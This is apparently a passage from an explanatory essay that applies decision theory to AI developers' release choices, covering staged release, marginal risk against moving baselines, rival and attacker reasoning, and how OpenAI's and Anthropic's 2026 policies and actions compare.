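| Full release against staged release | 0.04 | 0.13 | Staged release, by 9 |

The verdicts are consistent with each other and the margins add up (4 + 5 = 9), as they must when each option has its own fixed probability.

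Staging is worth more if the developer learns from it. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of misuse after full release is equally likely to be 0.07 or 0.33, so the average is still 0.20. If the early stage shows which is correct, the developer can go on to full release in the safe case, for a total of 3, and keep access limited in the dangerous case, for a total of −1. The average is 1, so the information adds 2. This works only if the developer can stop the release halfway. It cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers needed to run the model) once it has published them.

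### When rivals change the baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk with a release minus the risk without it, against a stated baseline. In the basic example it is 100 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 15, which is more than the benefit of 10. But the baseline moves when other developers release their own models. Suppose five developers release similar models one after another, and each release adds 0.03 to the chance of misuse:

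| Models released | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If each developer takes the situation just before its own release as the baseline, each finds a marginal risk of 3. The five figures add up to 15, the true increase, because each step starts where the previous one ended. This works for steps of any size. If each developer instead measures from the original 0.05, the figures are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. They add up to 45 because each figure also includes the increases from all earlier releases.

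Even developers who add up the risks correctly can misjudge the benefits. Suppose each earns 4 from its release, which is more than the marginal risk of 3. If all of this is new value, the five releases have a total benefit of 20 and a total risk of 15. But if the later models mostly take customers from the earlier ones, the total benefit to society may be only 10. Each release then seems to gain 1, while the series loses 5. A rule that ignores any increase below 0.04 has a similar weakness. It allows all five releases, although it would forbid a single release that raised the chance by the same total of 0.15.

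Marginal risks also fail to add up when each developer takes the other's release for granted. Suppose there are two developers, and either model alone is enough to raise the chance of misuse from 0.05 to 0.20. Each would gain 10 from release and counts the full harm of 100:

| Total for one developer | The other withholds | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −10 | −10 |
| Withhold | −5 | −20 |

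If the other developer's release is already settled, the marginal risk is 0 and releasing is better by 10. But if both developers reason this way, they add 15 to the risk while each reports adding nothing, and both end up with −10 when they could have had −5. If each expects the other to withhold, withholding is better for both. The baseline the developers choose can therefore become true because they chose it.

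### When rivals reason alike

A developer may also treat its own decision as evidence about what a rival will do. Suppose that the chance of misuse is 0.04 if neither releases. The developer's own release adds 0.06 and the rival's adds 0.10:

| Chance of misuse | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Release | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two companies hire similar people, run similar tests and face similar pressures. The developer therefore thinks the rival will release with probability 0.9 if the developer releases and 0.1 if the developer does not. The developer's decision does not influence the rival.

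The causal rule counts only the 0.06 that release itself adds to the chance of misuse. Whatever the rival does, release brings a benefit of 10 and adds expected harm of 6, so it is better by 4. Under the evidential rule, the chance of misuse is 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19 given release and 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.05 given withholding. The difference of 0.14 is above the limit of 0.10, so withholding is better, with an expected value of −5 compared with −9 for release. The margin rule agrees with the causal rule, because release looks better by 4 from either standpoint.

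This has the same structure as Jeffrey's case of the two prisoners. Both developers would do better if both withheld (−4 each) than if both released (−10 each). But the evidential argument works only if the correlation is much stronger here than it has to be in Newcomb's problem. If the developer's own release raises the probability of the rival's by d, the evidential rise is 0.06 + 0.10d, which exceeds the limit only if d is above 0.4. Self-knowledge could easily bring d below that. If the two companies tend to agree because they read the same safety tests, a developer that has already read them learns much less about its rival from its own decision.

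Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same work, and should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Here that means comparing −4 if both developers withhold with −10 if both release, which favours withholding even if their decisions are uncorrelated. The proposal concerns how members of a field should share responsibility, and someone who follows the causal rule can accept it as an ethical principle. It does not provide a prediction of the rival's decision, so a developer that follows it still gets −14 if the rival releases.

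The rules no longer disagree if the developer influences its rival. If its release causes the rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the causal rise is also 0.14 and both rules recommend withholding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei claims this kind of influence. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Timing could help distinguish influence from similar reasoning. A change in a rival's plans after an announcement it did not expect suggests influence, while a change in both companies' plans after the same worrying test result suggests common reasons.

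### When attackers prepare in advance

Some attackers may act before the developer decides. They might study its past releases, forecast what it will do, and start choosing targets if they expect a release. Suppose that release is worth −5 if they have prepared and 10 if they have not, while withholding is worth 0 either way. The forecast is nearly always right:

| | Given release (attackers have prepared) | Given withholding (they have not) |
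|---|---|---|
| Release | −5 | 10 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Under the evidential rule, release is worth −5 and withholding is worth 0, so the developer should withhold. Under the causal rule, release is worth 10 − 15q, where q is the developer's credence that the attackers have prepared. The developer should therefore release if q is below two thirds and withhold if q is above. But as the developer leans towards release, it has more reason to think that the attackers have prepared, so the decision is unstable, as in Death in Damascus.

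The margin rule recommends release, because the margin is −5 − 0 = −5 for release and 0 − 10 = −10 for withholding. If the forecast is right with probability r whichever option the developer chooses, the margins are 10 − 15r for release and 5 − 15r for withholding, so release is ahead by 5 however accurate the forecast is. The evidential rule recommends withholding only if r is above two thirds.

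A safe third option makes the margin rule's advice look worse. Suppose a staged release is worth 1 whether or not attackers have prepared, and they prepare only if they forecast full release. Compared with staged release, full release has a margin of −5 − 1 = −6. Staged release has a margin of 1 − 10 = −9, because a developer that chooses it could have gained 10 by surprising the attackers with a full release. Full release therefore beats both alternatives under the margin rule, even though a developer that chooses it expects to lose 5 and could have gained 1 for certain. Staged release would have to be worth more than 2.5 to win. A developer that is responsible for the people its model harms has good reason to prefer the evidential answer, staged release.

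The developer can also change the situation so that the rules agree. If it announces its decision before attackers prepare, their preparation is an effect of the decision. Release is then worth −5 under the causal rule too, and all three rules recommend withholding. *The Oracle's Gambit* uses this order of moves, with the lab committing first. If the developer instead keeps its plans so secret that nobody can forecast them, q is the same for both options, and all three rules recommend release if q is below two thirds. The rules disagree only when attackers can foresee a decision but cannot observe it.

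### How developers decide now

Developers do not publish calculations like these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do. A model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, for example, can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

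Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, defend this general approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 comment on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft recommended deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing the estimated risk with a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The researchers argue that these estimates are too unreliable to settle the decision. They argue that developers can measure capabilities more reliably, and so should use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one consideration among several.

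This is a strong objection to any mechanical use of the formula p(R) − p(W) < b/h. If the developer can say only that the rise in probability is between 0.02 and 0.20, it can't tell whether the rise is below a limit of 0.10. But a capability threshold doesn't account for whether attackers already have an equally capable model or whether release would help defenders more than attackers, and the formula includes both.

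OpenAI's framework covers substitutes in a separate clause headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

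The requirement to confirm the release avoids the trap in the two-developer example, since a forecast that a rival will release does not count. The last condition prevents two developers that both follow the clause from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But a third developer with very weak safeguards could let both of them drop to just above its level. The clause also gives no number for a meaningful increase, so a series of adjustments could each be allowed even if the combined change would not be. Another part of OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. A fixed baseline reveals a gradual build-up that a moving one misses, but it overstates what one more release would add once similar models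 are available.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, also refers to competitors. Rules of this kind make one developer's caution depend on another's. If two developers would each hold a model back only if the other did, they would be following their rules whether both withheld or both released their models.

The wording of these policies may matter less than what the companies have done since the summer of 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and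 develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that month but restricted access to its cyber capabilities.

In November OpenAI took staged release further. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that a small group of vetted customers would get a specialised model first, and all approved customers in the same access programme would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures support giving defenders a head start, since attackers with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws. However, the figures come from OpenAI itself, and they do not show how much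 the chance of misuse would rise with wider access.

Both companies have also held models back. OpenAI confirmed on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now prepares *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

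This assumes that the developer can lower the post-release misuse rate by waiting. In the invented example, full release becomes better than withholding only if better safeguards cut that rate from 0.20 to below 0.15, and better than staged release only if they cut it to below 0.11. The pause also shows that a developer may hold back without waiting for its competitors to do the same, although Amodei called even the six-week training delay significant because competition is so fierce.

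### Estimating the change in misuse

To apply any of the rules, a developer needs estimates of p(R) and p(W), and direct observation will not supply them. Telling a misuse rate of 0.05 from one of 0.20 would take about 75 comparable releases and 75 comparable decisions to withhold, if the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. By then the models and the attackers would have changed. Developers therefore have to estimate the parts separately:

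| What the developer needs to know | Possible data | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How much the model helps somebody who tries to misuse it | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model | Whether more people would try |
| How often attackers get past the safeguards | Automated attacks on the safeguards and rewards for outsiders who defeat them | Attackers with more skill or patience than the testers |
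| How many people try | Monitoring during a limited release | Attempts with stolen copies or rivals' models |
| What attackers would use instead | Uplift studies of rivals' models and of older tools | Models that rivals have not yet released |
| How much defenders gain | Flaws found and patches installed during early access | Defenders without early access |

Schuett and colleagues name three ways to check risk estimates: uplift studies, monitoring after release, and threat modelling, which traces how an attacker could cause harm. An uplift study alone can be badly misleading. In the example of the attacker who decides whether to try, it would measure the rise in his chance of success from 0.35 to 0.50. If the developer assumed that he was no more likely to try, it would expect the probability of misuse to rise by 0.02, when the true rise is 0.15. Monitoring would have to measure the rise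 in attempts.

The data on safeguards are improving. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards. Anthropic compared the system's results with those of outside participants in its reward programmes between April and September 2026. The target was for the system to find at least as much against its protections for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants combined, and in October the company declared the target met. A developer can use such results to estimate how p(R) changes when it strengthens a safeguard, but they are little help in estimating p(W), which depends on theft and on what other companies release.

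Staged release offers the best chance of measuring the effect of access directly. A developer could give approved customers access in random order and compare how quickly the early and late groups fix their security flaws. Because the order is random, any difference would be caused by access and not by more careful organisations applying first. The developer could not ethically run the same experiment on attackers, so it will probably always estimate defenders' gains better than attackers' gains.
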